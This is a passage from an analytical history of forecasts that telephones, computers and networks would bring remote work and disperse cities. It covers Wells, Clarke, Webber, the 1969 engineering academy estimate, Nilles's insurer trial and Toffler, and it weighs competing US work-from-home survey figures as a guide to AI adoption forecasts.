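# Forecasts that communications technology would change where people work: their record and its lessons for AI

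## What was forecast, what happened and how it is measured

Telecommuting, or telework, is paid work that people do at home or at a nearby centre, linked to their employer by telecommunications, instead of travelling to their usual workplace. The aerospace engineer Jack Nilles coined the word in the 1970s, but forecasters have thought for more than a century that telephones, then computers, then networks would let people work anywhere. Many also expected cities to thin out as a result. For most of that time, very little of this happened. In 1965 Americans worked less than 0.5% of their full paid days at home. By 2019 the share was still only about 7%, and most big cities were growing. The COVID-19 pandemic pushed the share above 60% within weeks, and it has since settled at roughly a quarter.

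### Four claims inside one forecast

Forecasters usually combined four claims: that remote work would become possible, how many people would do it, when, and how it would affect cities and travel. A forecaster can be right about one and very wrong about another, so each claim needs its own score.

How many people could work at home is the easiest thing to forecast correctly, but it is a poor guide to other outcomes, such as how many do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletins *29 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* (2019) and *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* cover 2017–18 and 2024–25 respectively. Yet in 2018 only 4.0% of workers worked at home three or more days a week. Employers' choices account for part of the gap. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) compares engineering vacancies at four carmakers in 2022.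 None of Tesla's offered any remote work, against 8% of Ford's, 23% of General Motors' and 45% of Honda's. In 2019 the share was near zero at all four.

A maximum-potential forecast counts everyone who could change their behaviour as if they would. Early forecasters drew their pool of possible telecommuters from information workers, people whose main economic activity is creating, processing or distributing information. Forecasts about AI often start from a similar quantity called exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that an AI system could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

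A forecast can be right about a change but wrong about its timing. Someone who predicted in 1980 that a quarter of all workdays would be at home by 2000 would have been wrong about the date but about right on the eventual share. The adoption lag, the time between a technology being good enough for a use and being widely used for it, can last decades when there is a coordination barrier, meaning that a change benefits each person or firm only if enough others make it too. The lag can end abruptly in a threshold event, a shock that pushes enough people to change at once that the new behaviour sustains itself.

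The claims about cities and travel concern second-order effects, which are the consequences of people adopting a technology. Examples are falling office rents and the drop in vehicle miles travelled (the total distance driven) that transport planners hoped telecommuting would bring. These effects depend heavily on the form that adoption takes. Hybrid employees, who split each week between home and the employer's site, skip a few commutes but still have to live within reach of the office. Only fully remote workers can move wherever they like. The effects also depend on whether electronic contact replaces meeting in person (a substitute) or leads to more of it (a complement).

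The effects of working from home are also not proportional to the number of days spent there. Davis (2024), in *The Big Shift in Working Arrangements*, imagines a team of five who used to hold every meeting in one room. Once each member works at home one day a week, on a different day from the others, the team spends only 20% of its days at home but has no fully in-person meetings.

### The American record since 1965

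The longest US series tracks the work-from-home share, the percentage of full paid workdays (six or more hours of paid work) that people do at home. Barrero and colleagues built it from time diaries for 1965 to 2019, in which people record each activity in their day, and from their Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), a monthly online survey they have run since May 2020. The share was 0.4% in 1965, 7.2% in 2019, 61.5% at the peak in May 2020 and 28.1% in June 2023. The latest monthly figure is about 26% for July 2026, from *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

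An older measure, the share of workers at home three or more days a week, also suggests slow change. *Why Working From Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) puts it at 0.75% in 1980, 2.4% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2018. The 2010 figure comes from a Census Bureau report, *Home-Based Workers in the United States* (Mateyka, Rapino and Landivar, 2012). The Bureau announced that report as evidence of a steady increase, with 4.2 million more people working at home than a decade before (Census Bureau, 2012). Both descriptions are fair, because the number was growing quickly but was still tiny.

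The long series peaks at 62% in May 2020, but that figure is a share of people at work that month, not of days worked, because the SWAA did not yet collect days. Some 42% of respondents were working from home, 26% were on business premises and nearly a third were not working, so the 62% is 42 out of 68. The peak is high partly because this calculation leaves out waiters and shop staff who had stopped working.

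The other problem is that the series switches from government diaries to an online survey exactly when the jump occurs. Diaries from before and after the switch show a smaller rise, from 7.2% in 2019 to about 20% in 2023. That is a little under threefold, compared with fourfold in the combined series. Everyone agrees that there was a jump, but its size is disputed.

Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting part of the rise with almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth. That figure depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. A straight line from 1965 to 2019 rises about an eighth of a percentage point a year and would have taken about another 150 years to reach 26%. Constant percentage growth over the same period would have taken about 24. Whether an old forecast counts as early or late depends on the same choice of curve.

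### Three quantities under one name

Much of the disagreement about how many people work from home comes from counting different things: those who ever work at home, those who mainly work at home, or the share of full days worked there. The first figure can be several times the second. Mokhtarian, Salomon and Choo (2004), in *Data and Measurement Issues in Transportation, with Telecommuting as a Case Study*, estimated that 10–12% of the US workforce telecommuted at least once a month in 1998. In 2010, only 2.4% of workers were at home three or more days a week. The three researchers doubted that anyone would ever settle on one definition, because the best one depends on the purpose. A firm selling home-office furniture has little need to separate employees from the self-employed, while a traffic planner wants to know how many trips disappear and on which days.

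The "mainly" measure of working from home, 13.9% in 2023, is in effect the share of workers who are fully remote. It comes from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which includes a question on how each person usually got to work last week. "Worked from home" is one possible answer, and respondents are told to pick the method that covered most of the distance. Someone who worked at home for four days and drove in on the fifth should therefore answer that they drove.

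Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, put the main surveys side by side for 2023, restricting each as far as possible to workers aged 20 to 64 above a low earnings or income threshold:

| Survey | What the figure counts | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Full days at home, share of full paid days | 28.7% |
| Household Pulse Survey | Days on which anyone in the household teleworked, share of a five-day week | 29.1% |
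| Household Pulse Survey | The respondent's own telework days, share of a five-day week | 24.9% |
| American Time Use Survey | Full days at home, share of full workdays | 19.8% |
| American Time Use Survey | Hours at home, share of hours worked | 22.3% |
| Current Population Survey | Hours at home "for pay", share of hours worked | 14.3% |

The surveys differ in method as well as in wording. SWAA respondents fill in an online form, stating for each day of the previous week whether they worked a full day and where. For the American Time Use Survey, interviewers telephone people and ask what they did from 4 a.m. the previous day to 4 a.m. on the day of the interview, and where they did each activity. In the Current Population Survey, the government's main monthly survey of the labour force, interviewers ask whether a person teleworked or worked at home for pay at any time last week, and for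 how many hours.

Current figures are just as far apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 22.6% of workers did some telework in the survey week in March 2026 (*22.6 percent of workers teleworked in March 2026*, 2026) and that telework made up 15.5% of all hours (*Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked*, 2026). Those two figures are consistent, because people who telework do about two-thirds of their hours at home. But the SWAA figure for the same month is 26.9% of full days (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, *Work from Home Rate*, 2026). It is hard to see how the share of days worked at home could exceed the share of people who did any work there, and differences in definition don't explain it.

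These surveys all record where people work. *Remote Work from the Office* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) reports a survey of college-educated Americans, which found that people spend roughly half of in-office days entirely on video calls or solo work. Forecasts that distance would stop mattering for collaboration may therefore have come true more fully than any work-from-home share suggests.

### Is the online figure too high?

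The Current Population Survey gives the lowest figure for remote work of the three main surveys, although it should give the highest because it counts even an hour of evening email. Buckman and colleagues attribute this to the wording. Until December 2023 interviewers introduced the questions with a reference to the pandemic, which may have led people to leave out remote work unrelated to it, and many people may not think of evening email as work "for pay". To test this, they asked a random quarter of their own respondents the official questions in October 2023 and another quarter a reworded version. The rewording raised the share of hours worked at home from 23% to 26%.

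In that experiment, wording accounts for only three points of the gap between the two surveys. The official questions still produced 23% among SWAA respondents, compared with 14.3% among the government's own. Most of the remaining nine points must come from who answers and how, though the SWAA sample also includes self-employed people, whom Buckman and colleagues drop from the government data. The official share of hours is still about 15%, years after the pandemic preamble was removed. Another possible cause of the gap is that the Current Population Survey lets one household member answer for another, and that person may not know how the other spent the working day. The diary survey does not allow this (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, 2026).

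Nicholas Decker (2026) argues in *How Many People Work From Home?*, an October post on his economics newsletter, that the SWAA is the survey in error. People who take online surveys, he says, work online more than others of the same age and education. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, so a 27% share of days would mean that over 70% of the feasible work is already remote. When Decker had an AI model recode the occupations by what employers would accept today, the 37% fell to 25%. He also objects to a SWAA table that gives a figure of 20% for food and accommodation, since baristas and hotel maids do not work remotely. He prefers the time-use figure of about 20% for the whole economy.

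The ceiling argument is weaker than it looks, because hybrid workers whose jobs can't be done entirely from home still work some days there. The SWAA supports a better version of the argument. In the year to August 2026, 12% of full-time employees in the survey were fully remote, 26% were hybrid and 62% were on site. So 38% worked at home at least one day a week, slightly more than the 36.9% of wage and salary workers whom government statisticians count as able to work at home at all. The two populations differ somewhat, but the shares are close.

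Decker has found a real fault in the figure for food and accommodation, though not quite the one he describes. The 20% is the average share of work done at home in mid-2022, not a share of workers. In SWAA data for early 2023, which exclude people who failed attention checks, employees in hospitality and food services averaged 0.65 days a week at home, or about 13% of a five-day week. That is still too high to be credible, given that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026) puts the share of workers in accommodation and food services who did any telework at 3.9%. Careless answers are a likely cause, because random answers can only raise a rate that is truly near zero. In finance or software they might lower it, so the food figure is evidence of noise but does not show how far off the national total is.

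The SWAA team concedes that the survey misses people who never use a computer or smartphone, that the raw sample has too few less-educated people, and that after reweighting by age, sex, education and earnings, the sample may still have too many tech-savvy people, especially among the least educated. The team discards about 16% of responses because they were completed too quickly and, in some analyses, roughly another 12% for failed attention checks. It disputes how much the remaining bias matters.

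Employer surveys offer a check that does not depend on an online panel of workers. In November 2024 managers in the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty reported working patterns implying that 20% of full days were worked at home, against 22% for comparable SWAA respondents (full-time employees of firms at least five years old). *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View*, by Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, also finds about one day a week in a much larger Census survey of more than 150,000 firms. The SWAA therefore agrees well with employers' reports for ordinary employees of established firms. Its headline figure is higher than the time-use estimate partly because it includes the self-employed and contractors, whom the time-use estimate leaves out. Nearly half of them worked fully remotely in 2023, and Buckman and colleagues find that excluding them closes almost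 half the gap between the two surveys.

Their preferred figure is a quarter of paid workdays. It comes from an average weighted by sample size, so it depends mostly on the Pulse survey and its loose household question, and a large sample does not prevent bias. The safest estimate seems to be about a fifth for employees and somewhat more for all workers.

### One forecast against three yardsticks

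In March 2021 Barrero and colleagues forecast that Americans would do 20% of full workdays at home once the pandemic ended. They had asked SWAA respondents what their employers were planning for 2022 and later. The forecast was more than eight points below the SWAA's 28.7% for 2023, almost equal to the time-use diaries' 19.8%, and about six points above the Current Population Survey's 14.3% of hours.

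The SWAA is the fairest of the three measures because the forecast came from it, so any over-representation of remote workers in its panel would affect both the prediction and the outcome. By that measure, the 20% forecast was too low. The forecast was also for a fourfold rise from the pre-pandemic share, then estimated at 5%. A later series from the same researchers rises from 7% to 28%, which is exactly fourfold. The diaries support the 20% figure but show the share rising less than threefold.

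## Forecasts before 1973: telephones, cars and the dispersed city

Until 1973 nobody had tried out remote work in a company and studied the result, so forecasters had to argue from what the technology could do. The novelist H. G. Wells made a careful early attempt in *Anticipations* (1901), a book of forecasts for the new century. He admits that he had once assumed that London, having grown sevenfold in a hundred years, would do so again in the next hundred. In the book he argues instead that big cities will spread out until the words "town" and "city" are as out of date as "mail coach".

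Wells reasoned that few people will spend more than an hour each way getting to work, so the speed of transport limits how wide a city can be. If people walk, the city can reach about four miles from its centre, and if they use horses, seven or eight. A cheap train averaging 30 miles an hour would extend the radius to 30 miles, an area of more than 2,800 square miles. Wells thought that by 2000 a Londoner might live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. He also expected London's population to pass 20 million, spread thinly over this larger area.

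In this forecast the telephone only assists the train and the motor car. A businessman could "sit at home in his library and bargain, discuss, promise, hint, threaten", and for many firms "only habit, tradition, and minor considerations" still kept the office in London. Wells's example was book publishing, which he thought no longer needed to pay high rents in town. He made an exception for people tied to large establishments that needed personal supervision, but a great deal of twentieth-century office work was done in such places.

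Wells was right that faster transport would spread cities out, but he overestimated their size. Greater London had about 7 million people in 2001, and even its wider commuting region fell well short of 20 million. His forecast about the telephone was much less accurate, since more than sixty years later Americans still worked less than 0.5% of their full workdays at home. Suburbs grew because people could drive or take a train to an office, so their growth is not evidence that remote work was coming.

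### What the telephone did to cities

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his collaborators compared predictions of the telephone's effects with what had happened. They gathered the predictions from what inventors, businesspeople, journalists and scholars had written between 1876 and the Second World War.

The best forecasters understood both the technology and its market. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company and described a network in which a central exchange could connect any two subscribers, which is roughly what the industry later built. The prediction that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the system's developers or experts in law enforcement.

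Having to raise money for a network probably improves forecasts, because the forecaster must work out who will pay for it and why. But Bell's letter was a business plan as well as a prediction, and people who build a system have some power to make their forecasts come true. They have much less power over indirect effects such as the shape of cities, so the insiders' good record may not extend to them.

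Pool found that the telephone helped both the skyscraper and the suburb. Managers no longer had to sit beside the factory they ran, so firms could gather their head offices downtown, and in tall buildings calls replaced messengers who would otherwise have crowded the lifts. Calls also let other firms and households move out to cheaper land without losing touch. Moss (1998), in *Technology and Cities*, quotes the geographer Jean Gottmann, who similarly said that the telephone freed offices from the operations they directed and also helped to gather them in large clusters. Wells had counted the telephone only among the forces pushing outwards. Nobody could have predicted which effect would be stronger from the falling price of calls alone.

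### Cities without commuters

By the 1960s, satellites and computers had given forecasters more reason to think that distance would matter less. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told viewers of the BBC's *Horizon* in 1964 that, "perhaps only 50 years from now", a man could run his business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. He said that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand. He also predicted that men would "no longer commute" but would "communicate" instead, and that the city would lose its purpose as a meeting place.

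Fortune (2024) calls Clarke's predictions about work exceptionally accurate, which is fair for his claim about what would be possible. By 2014, an executive with a laptop could work from Bali. Clarke's claims about behaviour and cities were inaccurate. According to Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular Arthur C Clarke Predicts the Future* (2025), he expected people to stop caring about cities after 2000, yet in 2019 remote work was still rare and most big cities were growing.

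Melvin Webber, a planner at the University of California, Berkeley, had a more developed theory. He had worked on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system, before he began to doubt that planners should think about places at all. In essays of 1963 and 1964 he described the "nonplace urban realm", a community of people connected by shared interests, however far apart they are. His example was a biochemist who works in a laboratory while taking part in projects around the globe. Webber saw the city as a giant switchboard, defined by how easily people can reach one another. People who can reach others easily from anywhere can therefore live an urban life on a farm. By 1968 he was writing of a "post-city age".

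Readers disagree about whether Webber thought cities would decline. Goodspeed Update's *Placeblogs and the Nonplace Urban Realm* credits him with seeing that urban places would stay important. Teitz (2006), in *Melvin Webber and the "Nonplace Urban Realm"*, grants that Webber never said central cities would wither away but thinks he clearly implied it. Teitz, a Berkeley colleague, thinks Webber got the growth of suburbs right but missed the lasting power of face-to-face contact. He adds that the skyscrapers of Shanghai and Mumbai only seem to count against the theory, because they too are products of the worldwide networks Webber described. But if sprawl and skyscrapers both confirm the theory, it does not forecast where people will live or work. Webber himself was more definite in *Spread-City Everywhere*, an editorial from 2004, where he still held that the move to the edges of cities was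 "unambiguous everywhere".

In 1969 the *Washington Post* carried a similar argument from Alan Kiron, a US Patent Office scientist, who thought that computers and electronic communication could change how people lived and worked. He called the idea "dominetics", a word that never caught on. According to The Conversation, it combines domicile, connections and electronics. In 1970 the geographer Ronald Abler wrote that advances in sending information might soon allow decision-making to move out of the big metropolitan centres.

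### The office as a message exchange

These writers shared an argument, though few set it out in full. They reasoned that an office exists to move information, and that wires can move information more cheaply than trains and cars can move people. They therefore expected the office to disappear and the dense city centre to lose much of its purpose.

Gifford Young, who worked at NASA, stated it most clearly. His conference paper *Commuters -- Stay Home!* (Young 1971) argues that white-collar work consists of handling messages. Answering a letter, looking something up in a file and sitting in a meeting are all ways of taking in information and passing it on. Young therefore describes office workers as "nodes in a message-processing network" who could in principle sit anywhere the network reaches. He was also struck by how wasteful the existing arrangement was, with office buildings empty for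 128 of the 168 hours in a week. Someone who commuted an hour each way for forty years gave up the equivalent of ten working years.

The conclusion follows only if an office does nothing except pass on messages, and nobody had tested that. In 1998, Moss broke this premise into three beliefs: that people always handle information more efficiently electronically than in person, that they place little or no value on the social side of work, and that the physical setting does not help them perform better. An office is also where managers supervise, newcomers learn by watching, and colleagues come to trust one another. Economists later built a theory of cities on the value of face-to-face contact, and some argued that cheap calls can lead to more meetings.

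Young partly recognized the problem. He wanted remote workers to come in at intervals "for orientation and motivation", and he accepted that managers often have to persuade people in person. He also limited his claim that office workers could be anywhere to work that did not require being close to colleagues, but he had no way of knowing how much work that was.

### The first number

The National Academy of Engineering, a body that advises the US government, put a figure on the idea in August 1969. Its Committee on Telecommunications assumed, for each white-collar occupation, what percentage of work-related trips telecommunications could replace, and then applied the percentage to the number of workers. Young reprinted the results. Dividing the committee's totals by its percentages gives the size of each group:

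| Occupation | Trips assumed replaceable | Workers in group (millions) | Result (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 65% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Managers, officials and proprietors | 20% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Clerical | 75% | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| Sales | 5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| All white-collar workers | 50% | 33.1 | 16.6 |

The percentages were guesses. In *Overestimation Reduction in Forecasting Telecommuting as a TDM Policy*, Tal reconstructs how the committee estimated the driving that telecommunications could save. It multiplied the number of commuting trips by a substitution coefficient for each occupation. It took the share of all trips that people make to earn a living from an unpublished 1955 work, and set the coefficients arbitrarily, with one version labelled "extreme optimism" and another at half that level. Tal, a transport researcher who compared 13 such forecasts, calls this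 a "back of the envelope" model with no data on whether people could work remotely or wanted to.

Tal also lists the questions a full forecast would have to answer. The 1969 committee made its own estimate for only one of them, who could do it. It ignored who would want to and who actually would, and it assumed the maximum for how often people would do it, for how long, and how far they would otherwise have travelled. It also left out the possibility that people might move further from work or make other trips instead. The result was almost purely a forecast of maximum potential, and several forecasters in the late 1970s reused its factors.

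The total also depends heavily on the guessed 75% rate for clerical workers, who make up more than half of the 16.6 million. Cutting that rate to 25% would lower the total to 10.7 million. The table also treats a share of trips as a share of people. Young reads the managers' 20% as each manager working at home one day a week, but in that case all 7.4 million managers would work remotely some of the time, not 1.5 million.

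The overall figure now looks quite good. The United States had between 70 and 80 million workers in the late 1960s, so 16.6 million was between a fifth and a quarter of them, which is about the share of paid workdays that Americans now spend at home. This match is mostly luck, because the committee gave clerical staff the highest rate and managers one of the lowest, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics now finds that managers telework more than clerical staff. The estimate also had no date, so it gave readers in 1969 no indication that the change would take fifty years.

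### Who would make the change

The committee did not consider how the substitution would work in practice, so Young proposed a form of hybrid work, nearly half a century before most offices tried it. He suggested that an employer start with typists, give them typewriters at home and have them come in on alternate days to deliver one batch of work and collect the next. That would halve their commuting without any telecommunications. Later the firm could send dictation by telephone.

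Young expected the main barrier to be behaviour rather than technology, because managers would have to judge output instead of attendance. To push them to change, he proposed that the federal government make firms pay employees for their commuting time and costs. A typist's journey would then cost the firm an extra $1,000 to $1,250 a year, and managers would look for ways to avoid the expense. In 1968 an engineer, T. J. Healy, had raised the harder problem that the employee, the company and society would each weigh the gains differently, and it was not clear which of them would decide.

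Because an employer who pays for commuting wants staff who live nearby, Young also expected people to move back into town, into buildings that combined smaller offices with flats. Clarke, by contrast, had spoken of the death of cities, and an electronics firm asked in a 1970 advertisement, "Is New York really necessary?" Young and Clarke started from the same technology but differed over who would pay for commuting, which the technology does not determine.

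Some people doubted the whole idea. Tal mentions an unpublished 1970 work by Mitchell, who argued that planners would have to find another solution to congestion. Doubters like Mitchell had no figures to set against the Academy's. Tal thinks this is typical of a new policy, since its potential is easy to calculate while the obstacles are described only in words.

Goldmark's *Communications for Improved Quality of Life* describes a second Academy study, which five federal departments and agencies joined to fund in 1970, on using communications to improve cities and create "a better rural life". *Communications Substitutes for Intra-Urban Travel* (1972), an article in a civil engineering journal, warned that new rapid transit lines could become economic liabilities if telecommunications dispersed the office jobs that planners expected downtown. The BART rapid transit system opened a month later,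 and office commuters rode it into San Francisco until 2020.

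## The first telecommuting experiments and the electronic cottage, 1973 to 1985

Jack Nilles wanted to replace guesses like the National Academy of Engineering's with a trial inside a company. He had spent the 1960s in the aerospace industry, partly on designs for spy satellites, and his interest in the subject grew out of a wasted trip. In *Jack Nilles* (Abram, 2022), an interview for the Archives of IT, he described flying overnight from Los Angeles to brief an Air Force official at the Pentagon, then learning after lunch that the meeting was off and flying home. The floor above his office had a secure video link to the Pentagon, but only generals could use it.

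Some years later an urban planner asked Nilles why people who could put a man on the moon couldn't do something about traffic. Nilles proposed a study of replacing commuting with telecommunications, but his employer, the Aerospace Corporation, did not want to hire the sociologists and lawyers it would need. The University of Southern California gave him a job instead, and the National Science Foundation paid for the research. People didn't understand the project's official title, which referred to a "telecommunications-transportation tradeoff", so he coined "telecommuting". With employers he preferred "teleworking", because they wanted to be sure that people were working. After the oil embargo began in October 1973, the project became about fuel as well as traffic.

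### The price of a commute and the price of a phone line

The company that agreed to take part was the Los Angeles division of a national insurer, with more than 2,000 employees. Its concern was staffing rather than traffic. It employed many recent high-school graduates as clerks, about a third of them left each year, and it had to pay extra to get people to work downtown.

According to The Conversation, the employees travelled an average of 34.4 kilometres a day, at a total cost of $2.73 million a year in 1974 prices. That is roughly $1,350 per person a year or, over 240 working days, about $5.70 a day and 17 cents a kilometre.

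In 1973 a clerk working at home would have needed a terminal connected by telephone to the mainframe downtown for the whole working day, at about 30 characters a second. An eight-hour call would have had to cost less than 1.2 cents a minute to be cheaper than a $5.70 commute, not counting the terminal. Nilles told Abram that phone charges ruled this out.

His answer was the satellite centre, an office close to where employees lived. A minicomputer there would collect everything the clerks typed and send it downtown overnight on a single line. If fifty clerks shared the line, its cost could be weighed against their combined commuting costs of about $285 a day. The personal computer later let one person do the same, storing a day's work and sending it in a call of perhaps 20 minutes. A call of that length would cost less than the 1974 commute at any rate under 28 cents a minute.

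In *Telecommunications-Transportation Tradeoffs*, Nilles, Carlson and colleagues (1974) asked whether it was economic for organisations to decentralise, whether the technology was good enough and whether people could communicate well enough through it. They concluded that existing and near-term technology made decentralising economic. *The Substitution of Communication for Transportation*, a 1977 case study of an insurance company, reached a similar conclusion using a mathematical model to determine how many offices to open and where.

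Nilles also compared the energy used by commuting and telecommuting, although EDP Analyzer's *Experiences with Tele-commuting* (1982), a report for computing managers, describes his ratios as costs. Commuting by car used 29 times as much energy as telecommuting, public transport with a normal number of passengers 11 times as much, and full public transport only twice as much. A driver who switched to a full bus would therefore have saved about 96% as much energy as one who switched to telecommuting. By 1982 Nilles thought the ratios were probably too high, because cars had become more efficient.

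The national saving would also have been smaller than you would expect from the ratios. According to the introduction to *Talk is cheaper*, Nilles's 1976 article for an engineering magazine, commuting by car accounted for about 4% of US energy use. Information workers made up nearly half the labour force, so if all of them had stopped driving to work, the country would have saved around 2% of its energy, though a larger share of its oil.

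### What happened at the insurer

The trial lasted about nine months. Employees worked at terminals in the satellite office, couriers carried the paper in batches, and clerks telephoned when they needed a decision from an underwriter. Nilles reports in *Commentary*, his chapter in a 1985 book, that productivity rose 15% among clerks and underwriters and that turnover fell from 33% to zero.

The significance of zero turnover depends on how many people took part. If a third of staff leave in a year, about a quarter leave in nine months, so a group of ten would lose nobody about one time in twenty by chance. In a group of fifty, that would almost never happen. Timing is a bigger problem, because the United States entered a recession in late 1973 and people tend to keep their jobs in a recession. Petrol was also scarce, which made an office within walking distance unusually attractive. The 33%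 seems to be the company's usual annual rate, but a fair comparison would use the turnover among downtown staff during the same months.

Nilles estimated that the insurer would gain $4 million to $5 million a year if it continued the project. That is at least $2,000 for each of its 2,000 employees, well above what they spent on commuting. Employees also paid for their own commutes, which cost the company money only through the higher wages it paid downtown. So the business case depended mainly on output, turnover and, as Computing's *Fifty years of telecommuting* notes, cheaper office space, and less on the trade-off between travel and telecommunications in the project's title.

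The company stopped anyway, and Nilles has given two reasons. In *The Original Report*, a page on his website, he writes that the president ended the programme "because of its radical nature". In the interview with Abram, he said that the firm had no union and feared that organisers could win over small suburban offices one at a time. A few months later he described the idea to a planner at the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The planner also thought it was terrible, objecting that unions would never be able to organise workers scattered across a city.

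The company and the planner could not both have been right about organising, but each saw a threat to its control over the workforce. The president had to weigh an outside researcher's estimate of the savings against a risk that nobody had quantified. The clerks would have had shorter journeys to work, but they did not make the decision. The insurer could have kept its satellite offices whatever other firms did, so a need to coordinate with them does not explain the refusal.

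Both explanations come from Nilles, who spent the rest of his career promoting telecommuting. The insurer may not have believed his estimate of $4 million to $5 million. The history may also be more complicated than he remembers, since Nilles (1976), in *Talk Is Cheaper*, presented the insurer's "decentralization decision" as a practical illustration of telecommuting. Perhaps the company had planned some suburban offices for its own reasons.

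In Government Executive's *The Invention of Telecommuting*, Nilles says that technology "was not the limiting factor" and that management culture mattered far more, in 1974 and since. This fits the satellite office, which worked with 1973 equipment, but not working at home, which he says was too expensive at the time. Thirty years later, the same insurer was again offering its employees telecommuting.

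### Toffler's electronic cottage

Alvin Toffler, already famous for *Future Shock* (1970), moved the idea from the suburban office to the home. In *The Third Wave* (1980), he argued that factories and offices had taken work out of the home and that computers would bring it back. He called the result the "electronic cottage".

Toffler said that if even 10 to 20% of the workforce moved home over the next 20 to 30 years, the economy, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition. He called this a possibility worth thinking about and did not predict how many people would work from home. Nothing close to such a shift had happened by 2010. The United States has since passed his threshold on most measures, yet family life and politics have not changed beyond recognition because of it. He seems to have greatly overestimated the effects of crossing the threshold, although six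 years is a short time to judge.

He expected the home to become "a central unit in the society of tomorrow", with larger economic, medical and educational roles. Time's *The Computer Moves In* describes his cottage as a "Utopian abode" where the whole family works. But in interviews with home workers, Margrethe Olson, a researcher at New York University, found that paid work and child care did not combine well, and that most parents who worked at home had someone else look after their children part of the time. Some companies nevertheless treated telecommuting as an alternative to providing day care.

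Toffler's view of cities differed from Arthur C. Clarke's. Time's writer took the electronic cottage as a sign that the great city might be doomed, but Toffler also thought that people who could change jobs without moving house would stay longer in one place, making neighbourhoods more stable. Both effects are plausible, and nobody in 1980 had data to show which would be stronger.

As his main hedge, Toffler wrote that it would be a mistake to underestimate the need for face-to-face contact in business and the unspoken communication that comes with it. Melvin Webber's critics later raised the same objection, but Toffler's forecast otherwise takes little account of it.

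At a 1988 conference on home offices, he said that critics had called the idea "Utopian or just plain nutty", but that far more people now worked at home than he had imagined ten years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Technology Opens Door for More Workers to Stay at Home*. The newspaper reported that 6 million people, or about 5% of workers, worked full time out of their homes. That is about twice the share who were at home three or more days a week in 2010, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. The 6 million probably included many people who ran small businesses from home and had no employer to telecommute to.

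### The state of telecommuting by 1985

The National Research Council's *Office Workstations in the Home* (1985), which contains Nilles's chapter, gives the best picture of how far telecommuting had come in practice. Its case studies cover an American Express project for people confined to their homes, clerks at Blue Cross/Blue Shield of South Carolina, professionals in the US Army, managers at the telephone company Mountain Bell, and F International, a British software firm that had relied on part-time home workers for 20 years.

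Nilles counted more than two dozen companies and government agencies that had tried telecommuting, up from one in 1973. He estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people had arranged to telecommute on their own, outside any formal programme. That was roughly one in 4,000 of the approximately 107 million people working in the United States, and about one in 2,000 information workers.

Satellite centres, which Nilles had thought the practical form of telecommuting, were still rare. EDP Analyzer explained that companies struggled to find a group that could move out together, because professionals and managers needed to see colleagues in other departments. It reported no examples of neighbourhood centres shared by several employers, which Nilles had also proposed. The most common arrangement was for professionals to work at home occasionally, because this required almost no change from the employer.

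In an interview, George Cannon, a software specialist, described how he worked remotely. He lived 180 miles from his employer, Logicon, and visited for two days every fortnight. He kept a library on microfiche, had no photocopier and spent about $100 a month on telephone calls. He also sent out memos and a newsletter so that colleagues would see his name about twice a week, whether or not they read them. Many did not realise that he worked elsewhere. Even so, Cannon doubted that more than 10% of the company's employees could work at home, whereas forecasters counted half of the labour force as information workers.

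Employers often started these schemes for reasons that did not apply to most of their staff. Control Data, a computer company, began its programme in 1978 to retrain employees on long-term medical leave as programmers. It estimated that keeping one person on leave from age 45 to 65 cost $365,000, and it sold the retraining course to other firms for about $25,000.

Other employers wanted to attract or keep people with scarce skills. In the early 1970s, Nilles had expected that few people would want to work at home, because they would miss their colleagues. By 1985 he believed that the chance to work at home was a stronger inducement than salary. That may have been true of the people in the trials but not of office workers generally. Olson found that those who enjoyed working at home often felt they had enough bargaining power to ask for it.

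### Testing the reported gains

Nilles wrote that productivity had risen by at least 20% in all the cases in the book, with several claims of 50% or more for some workers. He also warned that agreed definitions of productivity were "as rare as unicorns". Some of the gains probably came from longer hours, which he listed among the causes. Someone who works an eight-hour day plus the hour they used to spend commuting produces 12.5% more without working any faster, though they may still prefer this to commuting.

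The home workers had all volunteered, and most were managers or professionals. Nilles accepted that this introduced some bias, but argued that they might well be typical of telecommuters over the next decade. That is a reasonable defence for predicting how well volunteers would do, but it gives little guidance on what would happen if a firm sent everyone home, as thousands did in 2020.

The trials were also short, and the longest in the book lasted about eight months. Nilles raised the possibility of a Hawthorne effect, named after experiments at the manufacturer Western Electric in which output rose whether managers made the lighting brighter or dimmer, apparently because workers were responding to the attention. Telecommuters knew that their managers were watching the results and that a poor outcome could end an arrangement they liked. Nearly every corporate trial was the work of a single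 enthusiastic manager, and some stagnated when that person left. Companies whose trials had gone badly had less reason to write a case study.

In one project from the period, a life insurance company hired Heights Information Technology Services to rewrite an old program using two programmers and a project manager, all working remotely. Over 18 weeks, the project manager logged a faulty terminal, missing manuals and client staff who were hard to reach. She removed one of the programmers, who was struggling to work remotely. The job finished 15 days late and about 20% over the original estimate. The client was partly to blame, because it kept changing its requirements and insisted on testing at its own site, which turned out to be unnecessary. Heights still concluded that there was no technical barrier to doing such work remotely.

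The gains reported in 1985 are therefore weak evidence for a figure as high as 20%, but there may well have been some gain. A randomised trial at a Chinese travel agency 25 years later found a gain of 13%, again among volunteers.

### The call for a ban

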